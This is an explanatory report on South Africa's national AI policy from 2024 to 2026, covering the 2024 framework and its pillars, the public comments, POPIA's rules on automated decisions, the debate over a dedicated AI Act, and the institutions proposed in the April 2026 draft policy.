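# South Africa's National AI Policy Framework and Draft National AI Policy, 2024 to 2026

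## The August 2024 framework: where it came from and what it says

South Africa's government is still developing a national policy on how the country should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), which leads the work, published the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* in August 2024. The framework is a short statement of aims and the first step towards a full policy. A much longer draft policy followed in April 2026, but the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it 16 days after publication because its reference list contained sources that do not exist. A new version is due before Cabinet by March 2027.

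### From the 2020 commission to the 2024 planning document

In 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which he chaired, with members from universities, business and civil society. The "fourth industrial revolution" is a popular name for the spread of AI, robotics, biotechnology and connected machines through the economy, after the revolutions of steam, electricity and computing. Ramaphosa received the commission's report on 6 August 2020, according to the Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020). Cabinet approved it the following month, as SAnews' *4IR Commission Report Recommendations gazetted* (2020) reported, and in October the department published it in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal.

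The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) makes eight recommendations: invest in skills, set up an AI institute, support advanced manufacturing, secure public data and open some of it for reuse, give incentives to new industries, build infrastructure, update regulation, and create a council to coordinate all this. The commissioners described AI as "a bedrock technology", treated it mostly as something for the state to build, and wanted research capacity inside government. Their recommendation on regulation covered intellectual property, the taxation of platform companies and the review of older statutes, including the Space Affairs Act and the South African Weather Service Act, but not biased or unsafe AI systems.

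There was no planning text devoted to AI until 5 April 2024, when the department launched its AI planning discussion document at a summit for government and industry. *The AI National Policy*, a summary by the law firm Werksmans, describes the document's contents. The document named priority sectors from agriculture to the military and proposed regulation tailored to South Africa over the period 2025 to 2027, with the European Union's AI Act as one possible guide. The harms it listed ranged from job losses and market concentration to "existential risks resulting from loss of control of AI models". It also gave an advisory role to the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa. Mining Weekly's *DCDT to establish artificial intelligence advisory panel* reported that the department also planned an expert council to guide policy and regulation.

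Lawyers were unimpressed with the execution. Werksmans thought the department had published a rough draft that was repetitive and in places contradictory. Mzekandaba (2024) collected other reactions in *South Africa's draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits*. Lucien Pierce, a technology lawyer, found errors and unfinished thoughts and wrote that the document "lacks clear deliverables and fails to allocate responsibility for their delivery". Pierce also pointed out that it never mentioned the Draft National Data and Cloud Policy, a separate government plan. AI systems learn from data, so an AI plan with no link to the data plan leaves open where the data will come from and who may hold it. Nathan-Ross Adams of the law firm Michalsons noted the same omission but considered the document "okay as a start", and the consultant Johan Steyn thought it comprehensive and impressive. Fin24's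 *It should be completely reworked* (2024) reported that the department was collecting stakeholders' feedback before taking the plan to Cabinet.

The next text the department released was different and much shorter. By then the department had a new minister, Solly Malatsi of the Democratic Alliance, who took office in mid-2024. Lawyers at Bowmans, writing in TechCentral's *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (2024), noted that the party's election manifesto had promised to use AI against cybercrime, and thought Malatsi might push for wider use and regulation of the technology.

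### How a policy is made and what force it has

The framework describes the South African policy cycle in four stages. The first is formulation, in which officials identify a problem and its causes using research, practical experience and what citizens report in surveys and consultations. The second is adoption, for which a proposal needs approval from several bodies in turn. Directors-general, the most senior civil servants in each department, examine it in their own forum (FOSAD). Ministers then discuss it in clusters, which are groups of ministries with related work, and Cabinet decides. According to the South African Government's guide to its structure, the directors-general organise themselves in clusters that mirror the ministers' and give them technical support. The third stage is implementation, with money, staff and a plan. The fourth is monitoring and evaluation, which may lead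 to revisions.

The Presidency's *Process Map for Application of SEIAS in the Development of Public Policies* (2022) requires a department to carry out a socio-economic impact assessment, which weighs the costs, benefits and risks of its options, before it starts drafting a policy. The department repeats the assessment on the draft, and a unit in the Presidency checks both assessments. The department then publishes the draft for comment and revises it before submitting it for final approval.

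It is unclear how much of this applies to a "framework". The Presidency's *National Policy Development Framework 2020* (2020), Cabinet's guide to policy-making, exempts "strategies and strategic frameworks" from its rules. It also describes a "pronounced confusion" over terms, with officials mixing up words such as frameworks, policies, regulations and legislation. The AI framework could be read as either a strategic framework or an early draft of a policy. ITLawCo, a law firm, recommended that the department carry out an impact assessment.

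The difference matters because the four kinds of text have very different legal force:

- **A framework** binds nobody. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, described this one as "non-binding" in *South Africa Advances in AI Innovation with a draft National Policy* (2024). The department can drop any part of it without a vote.
- **A policy** states what the government intends to do. Cabinet's approval gives it political weight inside the state, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The People's Assembly's *How Are Laws Made?* puts it flatly: "Policies are not laws."
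- **Regulations** do bind people and companies. They are subordinate legislation, which the Education and Training Unit's *The Policy and law-making process* places after the passing of an Act, because the power to make them comes from an Act. They do not go through the Cabinet system.
- **An Act** begins as a bill. Cabinet approves the government's bills, both houses of Parliament must pass them, and they become law when the president signs, as Parliament of South Africa's *How a Law is Made* explains.

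By convention, two discussion documents precede a bill, a green paper with early thinking and a white paper with a settled position. Parliament of South Africa's *Legislative processes* (2024), a chart for new members, still shows that route, although the Presidency's 2020 guide notes that departments often skip it. The AI framework is labelled neither a green paper nor a white paper. The database Digital Policy Alert files it under the heading *Adoption of national law on design requirements for ML and AI development*, though it is not a law and requires nothing of any developer.

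### Purpose and the Futures Triangle

The department released the framework in the first half of August 2024, and TechCentral's *South Africa publishes national AI policy framework* (2024) reported the release on 14 August. Some databases give the date as October, when formal consultation opened. The body of the framework is twelve numbered pages long. Its stated purpose is to promote AI in order to raise economic growth and well-being and to "position South Africa as a leader in AI innovation". Its "primary objective" is a strong AI ecosystem, which the department hopes to build through research, talent and infrastructure. The department also calls ethical development a "cornerstone", and it wanted the eventual policy to lead to separate strategies for sectors such as healthcare, education and finance.

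The department defined the problem using the Futures Triangle, a planning method from the work of Sohail Inayatullah. The planner lists three sets of forces and looks for the plausible future between them.

The *push of the present* consists of trends already under way. The framework lists four: rapid technical progress, the economic need to keep up, public demand for better services, and pressure to match international rules. It calls them "quantitative factors" but gives no numbers for any of them. The *pull of the future* is the set of goals people find attractive, here a transformed economy, social equity, sustainable development and leadership in Africa. The *weight of the past* covers what holds the country back: unequal access to technology, inequality rooted in historical injustice, institutional resistance to change, and laws that may not keep up with technology. The department then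 compared the sets in pairs to see where they reinforce each other and clash.

The digital divide shows how the method works. The framework treats unequal access to technology and education as a weight. This weight is in tension with the push, since people without a good connection fall further behind if firms and public services adopt AI quickly because competitors do. It also hinders social equity, which is part of the pull. The department concluded that the country must invest in "fundamental digital infrastructure", so its proposed measures include spending on 4G, 5G and fibre networks.

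That remedy addresses only part of the problem. The commission's 2020 report quoted a World Bank draft which found that mobile broadband already reached almost the whole population, and that the remaining divide "is explained more by affordability" and by the quality of access. More masts do little for households that cannot afford data. The framework lists the commission's longer diagnostic report as a reference, but has no measure on the price of data or devices and no target for access.

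### Twelve pillars, nine of them in the contents list

The department groups its proposed aims and measures under strategic pillars, but summaries differ on how many there are. Pinsent Masons' *South Africa takes first steps towards AI regulation* counts nine. Baker McKenzie numbers nine and then lists three more without numbers. ITLawCo counts twelve, as does the entry in the OECD's policy database, *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026).

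The confusion comes from the contents page, which stops at heading 6.9, on fairness and bias, while the body continues to 6.12. The three missing headings cover human control, professional responsibility, and cultural and human values. Each has an aim and two measures, in the same format as the rest, so twelve is the right count and the omission looks like a mistake.

| Pillar | Aim | Measures |
|---|---|---|
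| 1. Talent and capacity | A strong pool of AI skills | AI in curricula from school to university; specialised training; links between universities and industry |
| 2. Digital infrastructure | Good conditions for innovation | Supercomputing; 4G, 5G and fibre networks |
| 3. Research, development and innovation | Greater technical capability | AI research centres; public-private partnerships; money and incentives for research and start-ups |
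| 4. Public sector implementation | More efficient government | AI in administration and services; guidelines for its use by the state |
| 5. Ethical AI guidelines | Responsible use | Guidelines in line with human rights; compliance with relevant law |
| 6. Privacy and data protection | Protection of personal information | Common data practices in state and business; stronger data protection rules; openness about data use and storage |
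| 7. Safety and security | Protection of citizens and infrastructure | Cybersecurity for AI systems; frameworks for managing risk |
| 8. Transparency and explainability | Public trust | Systems with understandable outputs; openness about how they work; public awareness campaigns |
| 9. Fairness and bias | Equitable deployment | Methods to find and reduce bias; diverse training data |
| 10. Human control | Human oversight of AI | People involved in critical decisions; decision frameworks that put human judgment first |
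| 11. Professional responsibility | Responsible developers and users | A code of conduct; ethics training |
| 12. Cultural and human values | AI in line with society's values | Systems that promote well-being, equality and sustainability; wide involvement in policy-making |

### How far the ethics and safety pillars go

Most of the measures are a single sentence long, and their verbs are "develop", "promote", "create" and "ensure". On fairness, the department proposes to "develop methods to identify and mitigate biases in AI systems". It does not define bias or set a test that a system must pass. The companion measure calls for training data "representing all demographics". To check that, a developer needs to know the race, disability or health of the people in the data, but South Africa's data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), restricts the use of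 such information. The fairness and privacy pillars are therefore in tension, and the framework includes no way to reconcile them.

The privacy pillar is also brief. Its legal measure reads, in full, "Strengthen existing data protection regulations", and doesn't specify which rules are too weak. The pillar doesn't name POPIA or the Information Regulator, which enforces it. It also doesn't name the data and cloud policy, whose absence from the April document had drawn much criticism.

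Transparency and explainability get the fullest treatment. The department defines explainability as the ability to understand "how AI systems arrive at their decisions or conclusions". Transparency more broadly covers the open operation of a system, including the data it uses, the logic of its decisions and its possible effects. The framework gives four reasons to want explainable systems: people trust them more, developers can answer for them, biases become easier to find, and engineers can improve performance. But it commits only to "promote the development" of such systems. A person whom an algorithm turns down for a loan gains no right to an explanation. The reference list includes a 2019 paper in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. The department did not take up this choice between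 asking for an explanation after the fact and requiring a model that people can follow from the start.

The framework's wording on human control is firmer: "Ensure critical AI decisions involve human oversight". But it does not specify which decisions are critical, or whether the overseer must be able to reverse the outcome or only sign it off. The department added "especially in Generative AI", meaning systems that produce text or images. The emphasis is odd, since many of the decisions that matter most to individuals, such as credit scoring, rely on predictive systems that generate no text. Elsewhere, the framework states the general principle that AI should augment human decision-making, not replace it.

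The framework has two measures on safety. One is to put in place "robust cybersecurity protocols to safeguard AI systems", which protects the systems from attackers. The other, to "develop frameworks to identify and mitigate risks associated with AI", covers harm that a working system does to the public, but it contains no categories of risk, no testing before release and no duty to report accidents. Later texts would have to supply all the content of a risk-based approach, in which the law sorts uses of AI by potential harm and places stricter duties on the dangerous ones. The April document had named particular dangers, including loss of control. The framework lists job displacement, privacy concerns and "ethical dilemmas" as the risks of having no policy, but does not mention loss of control.

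None of the twelve pillars has a deadline, a budget, a sanction or a named body responsible for carrying it out. The research pillar promises "financial support and incentives" without giving a sum, and the professional code of conduct has no professional body to enforce it. Pierce's complaint that nobody was responsible for delivering anything in the April document applies more strongly here, because the framework also dropped the 2025 to 2027 timetable for regulation and the advisory role of the AI institute. These omissions can fairly be defended on the grounds that, in the department's own account of the policy cycle, "clear responsibilities, timelines, and performance metrics" belong in the implementation plan, two stages later. That defence works better for budgets than for the choice of a responsible body, which affects what rules are possible and which officials have to prepare for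 them.

### Regulation and "potentially an AI Act"

The framework's main statement on law, in the section on why the country needs a policy, is that the future policy would be the "foundational basis for creating AI regulations and potentially an AI Act". The department reasoned that regulators were already working towards rules and standards and needed a settled policy direction to base them on. In the Futures Triangle, the framework also argues that existing laws "may not be equipped" for the pace of technical change and need reform. It calls for alignment with international norms but does not say which ones, and it leaves out the European AI Act, which the April document had offered as a model.

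Andrew Attieh of Pinsent Masons called the framework "a clear statement of intent" to regulate and predicted a regime much like those for data protection or competition. The Bowmans lawyers expected legislation eventually. The text supports the expectation of some kind of rules better than it supports Attieh's prediction about the regime. It does not commit the government to creating a new regulator or giving existing ones a larger role, and the word "potentially" leaves the department free never to propose an AI Act.

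The order of the words also matters, because regulations need a parent Act. If the government made AI regulations before there was a dedicated AI statute, it would have to use powers that Parliament has already granted, for instance under POPIA, and the regulations could not exceed those powers. The framework does not identify which existing statutes could be used.

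## Comments on the framework, the argument over an AI law and the road to Cabinet, August 2024 to March 2026

The consultation on the framework began informally, and its deadline moved more than once. After the release in August 2024, Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Bowmans, pointed out that the department had not put the text on its own website and that nobody knew how or when it would take comments. Polity's *South Africa advances in AI innovation with new national policy framework* (2024) reported no deadline, but *The National AI Policy Framework* (Madondo, 2024), written for the law firm Werksmans, gave the deadline as the end of September and listed the email addresses of two officials.

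The department formally published the framework in October. Michalsons (2024) gave the date as 16 October and told clients to comment by 22 November. Fasken's *Disrupt or Conform* (2024) and Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* gave the dates as 25 October and 29 November, so the department probably reissued its notice and extended the deadline by a week. People who had seen the framework in August had fifteen weeks to respond, compared with five for those who waited for the October notice.

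The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies counted 32 submissions in its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), and the draft's reference list names 28 of them. Business is well represented, with Microsoft, Huawei, Kaspersky, Ernst & Young, the mobile operators' GSM Association and the trade bodies for banks, insurers and investment firms. The list also includes the Information Regulator, the state electricity company Eskom, the City of Cape Town, the Academy of Science, the Ethics Institute and several individuals. No trade union appears by name, although the framework had listed job losses among the main risks of AI.

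Every entry in the list has the same title, "Inputs to the South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework", so the list doesn't show what each submitter wanted. The University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law did publish a summary of its submission, in *Policy Advocacy*. Its lawyers describe six shortfalls in the framework: AI terms that were too broad, a lack of ethical oversight, existing statutes left out, unclear plans for regulatory reform, no mention of children's rights, and no role for parents and caregivers. They asked for provisions specific to children in the framework itself, because it would shape the policy that followed.

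Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, also commented, though it is not among the 28 named. It praised the attention to privacy and bias but complained that the framework "was not made readily accessible to the public", which fits the Bowmans lawyers' account of the release. Mozilla asked for a commitment to open-source AI, whose code others can inspect and reuse, and for clear ways to enforce the ethical guidelines. It also wanted a link to existing data policies, support for local infrastructure to reduce the country's dependence on global companies, and attention to AI's environmental impact and the treatment of workers.

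### The charge of vagueness

The most detailed criticism came on the day the consultation closed, from three researchers at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. In *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller (2024) welcomed the emphasis on evidence but shared the complaint that nobody was responsible for delivery. They added that there was no mechanism for coordination across sectors. The framework proposed a platform of stakeholders to guide implementation but did not say who would sit on it, how they would qualify or how they would make decisions. It was also unclear who would pay for new structures when budgets were already strained.

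They also objected to the framework's substance. It had no measure on the price of access, which their organisation's surveys had found to be among the biggest obstacles to using AI. It called for AI in school curricula without distinguishing between teaching pupils about AI and using AI to teach them. It had no plan to stop trained specialists from emigrating. It also overlooked the control that companies in the United States, Europe and China have over the hardware. The researchers suggested trade agreements to secure long-term access to it. They also argued that AI is a range of models that may need different rules.

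The law firm ITLawCo proposed nine improvements to the framework. Besides the impact assessment, they included mandatory ethical audits in sensitive areas such as healthcare and law enforcement, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The firm also wanted an implementation roadmap with regular monitoring. The mandatory audits would have changed the framework most, because they would have turned an ethical aim into a duty that companies could fail to meet.

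The usual reply is that a framework is only a first step. Its subtitle, "Towards the Development of South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy", supports this, and people in the department told Madondo that they meant to set out the policy "in broad strokes". In comments carried by Polity, Ashlin Perumall of Baker McKenzie also judged the work to be at "a very early stage of development". The reply is as fair for audit procedures as it is for budgets.

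The department's defence that the framework was a work in progress does not answer the criticism about institutions. Timcke and colleagues thought it was "not too early" to set out possible arrangements and encourage a debate between different models, and were not asking for a final choice. A consultation is the natural place for that debate, but without written options a bank or a children's rights group could only ask for its own concerns to be added. The public did not learn which model the department preferred until February 2026, eighteen months after the framework's release. The department later used much the same defence for the draft policy of April 2026, which it also called a "work-in-progress".

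### Section 71 and the loan refused by an algorithm

Whether South Africa needs an AI Act depends partly on what its existing laws already do. Lawyers usually start with section 71 of POPIA, which deals with automated decisions. The Government Gazette's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013) contains the full text. It bars a decision about a person when all of the following are true:

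- the decision has legal consequences for the person or affects them "to a substantial degree";
- it rests solely on automated processing of personal information;
- the processing is meant to produce a profile of the person, for example of their creditworthiness, health, location or performance at work.

There are two exceptions. A company may automate a decision connected with making or carrying out a contract if it gives the person what they requested, or if it takes "appropriate measures" to protect their interests. It may also automate a decision under a law or code of conduct that specifies such measures. For contracts, the measures must include a chance for the person to put their case and enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to let them do so.

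Webber Wentzel's *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications* illustrates the section with a bank loan. Suppose that someone applies online, and a model scores the application on past repayments, income and debts and refuses it within seconds. The score is a profile of creditworthiness and no human took part. The refusal very likely counts as a substantial effect, although Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, found no South African case that interprets the phrase. European data protection authorities treat the automatic refusal of online credit as a standard example under their own, similar rule. The bank therefore needs an exception, and because the applicant did not get the loan, it has to rely on appropriate measures. Small changes in the facts lead to different results:

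| What happens | Position under section 71 |
|---|---|
| The model refuses, and the applicant has no chance to respond | Forbidden |
| The model refuses, but the applicant learns the logic and can respond | Allowed under the contract exception |
| The model grants the loan | Allowed, because the bank met the request |
| The model gives a score, and a loan officer weighs the file and decides | Outside the section |
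| The model refuses, and a loan officer signs without looking | Unsettled |

The section's main weakness is the word "solely", as the case of the careless loan officer shows. On a literal reading, any human signature takes the decision out of section 71. European guidance closes this gap by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. POPIA has no such wording, and Novazi warns that companies could add token oversight to avoid the rule.

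Even when the section applies, it gives the applicant little. The bank must let them respond, but it does not have to have a person retake the decision, and it may not have to disclose that a model made it. Leipsig, in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, found no express duty to disclose this in the Act, since the notice that section 18 requires covers the collection of data and not what happens to it later. Novazi reads the same provisions as requiring companies to inform people about automated processing. If Leipsig is right, many applicants will never use their right to respond because they won't know they have it.

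This makes another dispute, over how to read section 71, more important. The section can be read as a prohibition, so that the bank must satisfy an exception before it uses the model, or as a right to object, so that the bank may use the model until somebody complains. Webber Wentzel's lawyers treat it as a prohibition. Novazi accepts that the wording supports both readings but also prefers to read it as a prohibition, because a right to object leaves people to police systems they cannot see.

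Credit law fills part of the gap. Under section 62 of the *National Credit Act, 2005* (2005), a lender that refuses credit must give the consumer the "dominant reason" in writing on request, though this may be as short as "too much existing debt". The duty applies whether a model or a person made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a person sign off on a model's refusal. Section 61 of the Act lets lenders choose their own scoring models as long as these do not sort people by race, sex or any other ground on which the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination. Someone who suspects a breach can go to an equality court. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that uses a seemingly neutral factor such as home address, which often correlates with race in South Africa.

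Existing laws cover AI less evenly outside lending. Moonstone's *Cabinet clears draft AI policy for public comment* lists the Consumer Protection Act, the Cybercrimes Act and two statutes on electronic communications among the laws that already apply to AI, and reports ITLawCo's advice that companies also check their systems against the Competition Act. Competition law is relevant to Timcke and colleagues' concern that companies with the most data will gain a disproportionate advantage. But it deals with conduct in markets, and a system can be unsafe or unfair without harming competition.

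### Does the country need an AI Act?

Some lawyers think these laws are a sufficient base. Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* flatly predicts that the country "will not pass a standalone AI Act" and that regulators will strengthen existing laws instead. The case for this approach is simple, since existing statutes already have regulators, courts and penalties behind them, whereas a new Act would take years. Webber Wentzel explains that POPIA even requires a company to get the Information Regulator's permission before it reuses identity numbers or similar identifiers for a new purpose to link them with another organisation's data.

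Annelle Kamper and Alex du Plessis make a fuller argument about the workplace in Pinsent Masons' *South African privacy law and global regulation can shape employers' AI governance*. Employment law does not expressly forbid employers from letting software decide whom to dismiss, but section 71 does unless an exception applies. Employment law requires a fair procedure, which largely overlaps with the right to respond. Each body of law fills gaps in the other, and Kamper and du Plessis consider the combination workable. They acknowledge, however, that South African law has no express ban on software that reads employees' emotions, as the European AI Act has, and does not require employers to treat dangerous uses of AI more strictly than trivial ones. They advise employers to follow international standards voluntarily in the meantime, but this protects only employees whose employers do so.

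Those who doubt that existing law is enough can point to three larger gaps. The first concerns liability. POPIA puts its duties on the "responsible party", which Leipsig defines as the body that decides why and how to process the information. In the loan example this is the bank, even if it bought the model from a foreign developer that will not disclose how it works. The bank must then explain logic to the applicant that it may not understand, while the developer, which does understand it, may have no duty to the applicant under section 71. Leipsig cites the 2019 complaints about Apple's credit card, when staff could not explain the algorithm's decision to a customer whose wife had received a lower limit. American regulators later cleared Apple and its bank of breaking fair lending laws, but the system remained just as hard to explain.

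General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are even harder to fit into the existing rules. Section 71 does not apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because the chatbot has not made a decision about anyone based on a profile. The rest of POPIA covers only personal information and excludes data that can no longer be used to identify anyone. The Act was written to protect privacy and cannot be interpreted as a product safety law, so a developer could comply with all of it and still release an unsafe model.

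The third worry is enforcement. Most of POPIA took effect in July 2020, but five years later Novazi found no case law on what counts as a substantial effect. Leipsig found no approved code of conduct that explained what "appropriate measures" meant in practice. A right that nobody has tested in court is a doubtful basis for regulating a whole technology. However, this argument does not clearly favour an AI Act, which would also need trained staff and money, and the state would have to find them for a new body as well as the old ones.

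None of these critics calls outright for a single AI statute, and most of the proposed reforms lie somewhere in between. Pansy Tlakula, who chairs the Information Regulator, took such a position at a webinar in May 2026. According to Juta's *POPIA and AI* (2026), Tlakula wants POPIA to remain the "legal backbone" of AI regulation, with AI-specific rules added, which would also keep the Information Regulator at the centre of the system. Novazi would amend POPIA itself to include an explicit right to an explanation, a clearer definition of the decisions it covers and independent audits of algorithms. Afriwise's *Speak Now or Forever Hold Your Peace* urged people commenting on the 2026 draft to press for clearer definitions of risk and stronger rights over automated decisions, without insisting on a particular statute. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, praised the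 draft as "expressly technology-neutral", a term for rules that address a harm whatever technology causes it.

The middle positions are the most convincing on decisions about individuals. The loan applicant's problems have specific remedies: a duty to disclose automation, a test for genuine human review and a definition of appropriate measures. Parliament could add the first two to POPIA in a short amendment, and the Information Regulator could work on the third through codes of conduct without waiting for Parliament. Duties on the developers of general-purpose models would need new legislation, whether or not it was called an AI Act, because POPIA has no provisions on which to base them.

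### From consultation to Cabinet

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gives no dates in its account of the work after the consultation. It says officials did desk research, compared other countries' policies, and consulted universities, companies, civil society groups and other departments. A working group examined the effects of AI on health, education, finance, agriculture and public safety. The reference list adds a 2025 submission from the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition, made after the public deadline. It also lists 2025 recommendations for a national AI strategy from the National Advisory Council on Innovation, published under the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation, so at least one other part of the state was working on AI strategy at the same time.

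On 24 February 2026, almost fifteen months after comments closed, the department briefed Parliament. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the draft had by then received its certificate under the socio-economic impact assessment system, and the directors-general in every cluster had agreed to it. The firm called this "a critical administrative hurdle" and took it as evidence of broad support across departments. The department had therefore carried out the assessment that ITLawCo recommended in 2024.

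No source explains in detail why the draft took so long, though the two clearances account for some of the time. The published draft still gave 2025/26 as the financial year for finalising the policy, but that year had ended on 31 March, ten days before publication. In February the department had given Parliament a more realistic timetable, with the final policy due in 2026/27 and sector strategies from 2027/28.

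The department also told Parliament at the briefing that it planned a multi-regulator model, in which existing authorities would each oversee AI in their own field, and did not intend to create a single AI regulator. This settled, at least for the moment, the institutional question that the framework had left open. The department named the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, as one of these authorities. Its reasoning was that the risks of AI differ by sector, for example between a hospital and a bank. Baker McKenzie compared the plan with those of the United Kingdom and India and contrasted it with the European Union's comprehensive Act.

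Moonstone reported that ITLawCo considered the model a pragmatic way to move quickly but warned of fragmented standards. The refused loan, for example, already falls under the Information Regulator for data protection, the National Credit Regulator for lending rules and the equality courts for discrimination. If each body develops its own standard for an adequate explanation, the bank may have to explain the refusal in three different ways. The model therefore needs someone to coordinate the regulators, and the draft published in April proposed new central bodies. Afriwise noted that it was unclear whether the Information Regulator, a proposed AI Regulatory Authority or an ethics board would lead on privacy, which is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance to Parliament.

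The department had hoped to publish the draft in March. Cabinet approved only its publication for public comment on 25 March 2026. The official notice describes this decision as "combined with the Special Sitting of Cabinet on 01 April". Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announced the approval on 2 April. In SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026), she listed six pillars: the five in Baker McKenzie's account of the February briefing, plus AI for inclusive growth and job creation.

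## The draft policy of April 2026: principles, new institutions and rules by risk

The draft policy is 86 pages long, compared with twelve for the body of the framework. The draft's vision is "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies chose education, healthcare and agriculture as the critical sectors, with public administration as a lever.

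The draft has six strategic pillars: skills; jobs and widely shared growth; governance; ethics and inclusion; the protection of culture together with ties to other countries; and deployment that puts people first. The department divided them into fourteen "strategic building blocks". Twelve are the pillars of the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* under the same or similar names, including the three missing from its contents page. The two additions cover start-ups and global collaboration. The draft also repeats the Futures Triangle, mostly word for word, so the structure changed less than one would expect from the draft's length.

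Most of what the draft policy adds to the framework is in its measures, several of which match complaints about the framework. The department proposes to treat internet access as a socio-economic right, monitor the price of cheap phones and tablets, and keep skilled specialists in the country. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes for start-ups. The privacy measures name POPIA and the National Policy on Data and Cloud. The largest additions are seven new public bodies and a plan to regulate AI by risk. The draft also replaces the framework's "potentially an AI Act" with "potentially future AI legislation".

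### Ethics and safety

The framework called for human oversight of critical decisions, "especially in Generative AI", and the draft repeats the phrase. It adds that critical systems should have built-in "safety brakes" and stay under human control at all times, and that consumers should be able to deal with a person "where feasible". The department also wants developers to use reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. This shapes a model during training but doesn't put a person in charge when a hospital or bank later uses it, so it cannot replace oversight of individual decisions. A more useful proposal is to specify how competent the overseers of high-stakes systems must be, which could make reviewers less likely to approve a model's output without checking it.

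The department adopted two principles on openness, "sufficient explainability" and "sufficient transparency". Organisations would have to explain outputs, especially in credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare, and notify people in plain language when AI affects them. This duty would settle the doubt over whether POPIA already requires notification. The draft has no test of what is sufficient. Ahmore Burger-Smidt of Werksmans fears that the word will entrench a lower standard than the United Kingdom's, where people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and to human intervention. The department chose the flexible wording to avoid burdening less risky applications.

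A passage in the draft on "black box" systems, whose workings are hard to inspect, advises the country to "carefully select use cases which require regulatory oversight" rather than reject every opaque system. Schutters (2026), in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?*, reads this as allowing developers to escape regulation by claiming that their models are too advanced to regulate. This reading is too strong, since the department also wants all high-risk systems to be open to audit. However, the department does not explain what happens when a high-risk system is also a black box.

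The other safeguards are more specific than anything in the framework, but their scope is often unclear:

- **Accountability.** Every institution that uses AI must have "a named accountable official or entity". Because of the last two words, a hospital could name itself.
- **Impact assessments.** These examine a system's effects on human rights and on gender equality. In one passage of the draft they are mandatory for all AI systems, and in another for public-sector systems.
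- **Certification and audits.** Independent certifiers would check high-stakes applications periodically, and the public would have access to the audits.
- **Children.** AI systems must not exploit children's behaviour for commercial gain, for instance through predatory advertising or game-like features that encourage excessive screen time. Developers should collect as little data about children as possible.

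The guiding idea behind these measures is Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence, community and shared responsibility. The department calls it "a beacon and a lens" and concludes that AI should serve the common good. Ubuntu fits well with some of the proposals, such as fair pay and psychological care for the digital workers who help build AI for foreign companies. But the department does not explain how a regulator would apply it when the common good conflicts with one person's privacy.

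The constitutional basis is firmer, but the drafting is careless. The department lists the sections of the Bill of Rights that AI must not violate but omits section 11, the right to life, which appears only among the rights that AI may "advance". The omission is surprising in a text about safety, though it has no legal effect because the Constitution applies anyway.

### Seven new bodies

The table shows what the department wants each new body to do and the main questions it left open.

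| Body | Proposed job | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate policy and implementation; monitor progress | Whether it would be under government influence or more independent |
| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce" ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness | Its independence, and what it could do to offenders |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems, issue certificates, assess effects on gender and human rights | Its legal powers and its rank beside existing regulators |
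| AI Ombudsperson Office | Hear challenges to AI-driven decisions and provide redress | Whether its findings would bind anyone |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate those harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine | Who would pay in, and which harms would qualify |
| National AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety with foreign counterparts; write guidelines | Whether it would test systems itself |
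| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Track government services to make them more efficient | What data it would collect, and who could see them |

Six of the seven bodies would govern AI or deal with its harms. The seventh, the monitoring centre, would instead use AI to monitor public services.

The draft does not propose an Act to create the regulator or the fund, and treats AI legislation in general as only a possibility. The regulator would need statutory powers to inspect companies that don't want to cooperate, and the fund would need them to collect compulsory contributions.

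The Superfund attracted the most attention. The department modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, which uses a fuel levy to compensate people injured in road crashes. According to Daily Investor's *South African motorists filling up with petrol and diesel pay billions*, the levy raises R45 billion to R48 billion a year, yet the fund is technically insolvent and has a claims backlog of around R100 billion. Daily Maverick's *Minister Creecy reaches into the past* (2026) reported that the Department of Transport expects electric and hybrid vehicles to reduce the levy's income and is preparing a different benefit scheme.

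The comparison also fails on fault, because the Road Accident Fund pays when a driver was negligent, whereas the Superfund is meant for cases in which nobody can establish who was responsible. Defining those cases would be difficult, because the developer, the data supplier and the organisation using the system can all blame each other. Michalsons suggested that the money could come from a levy on high-risk systems, compulsory contributions from organisations in sensitive sectors, or the state budget. The firm also warned companies that the fund would not remove their liability.

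### Where the mandates overlap

The new bodies would work alongside existing ones. The draft proposes a National AI Regulatory Forum, which the department would coordinate. Its members would be the communications regulator ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the Reserve Bank, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, a state research council (CSIR) and the trade department. The proposed AI Regulatory Authority, which the same section calls the "AI Regulatory Council", is not on the list.

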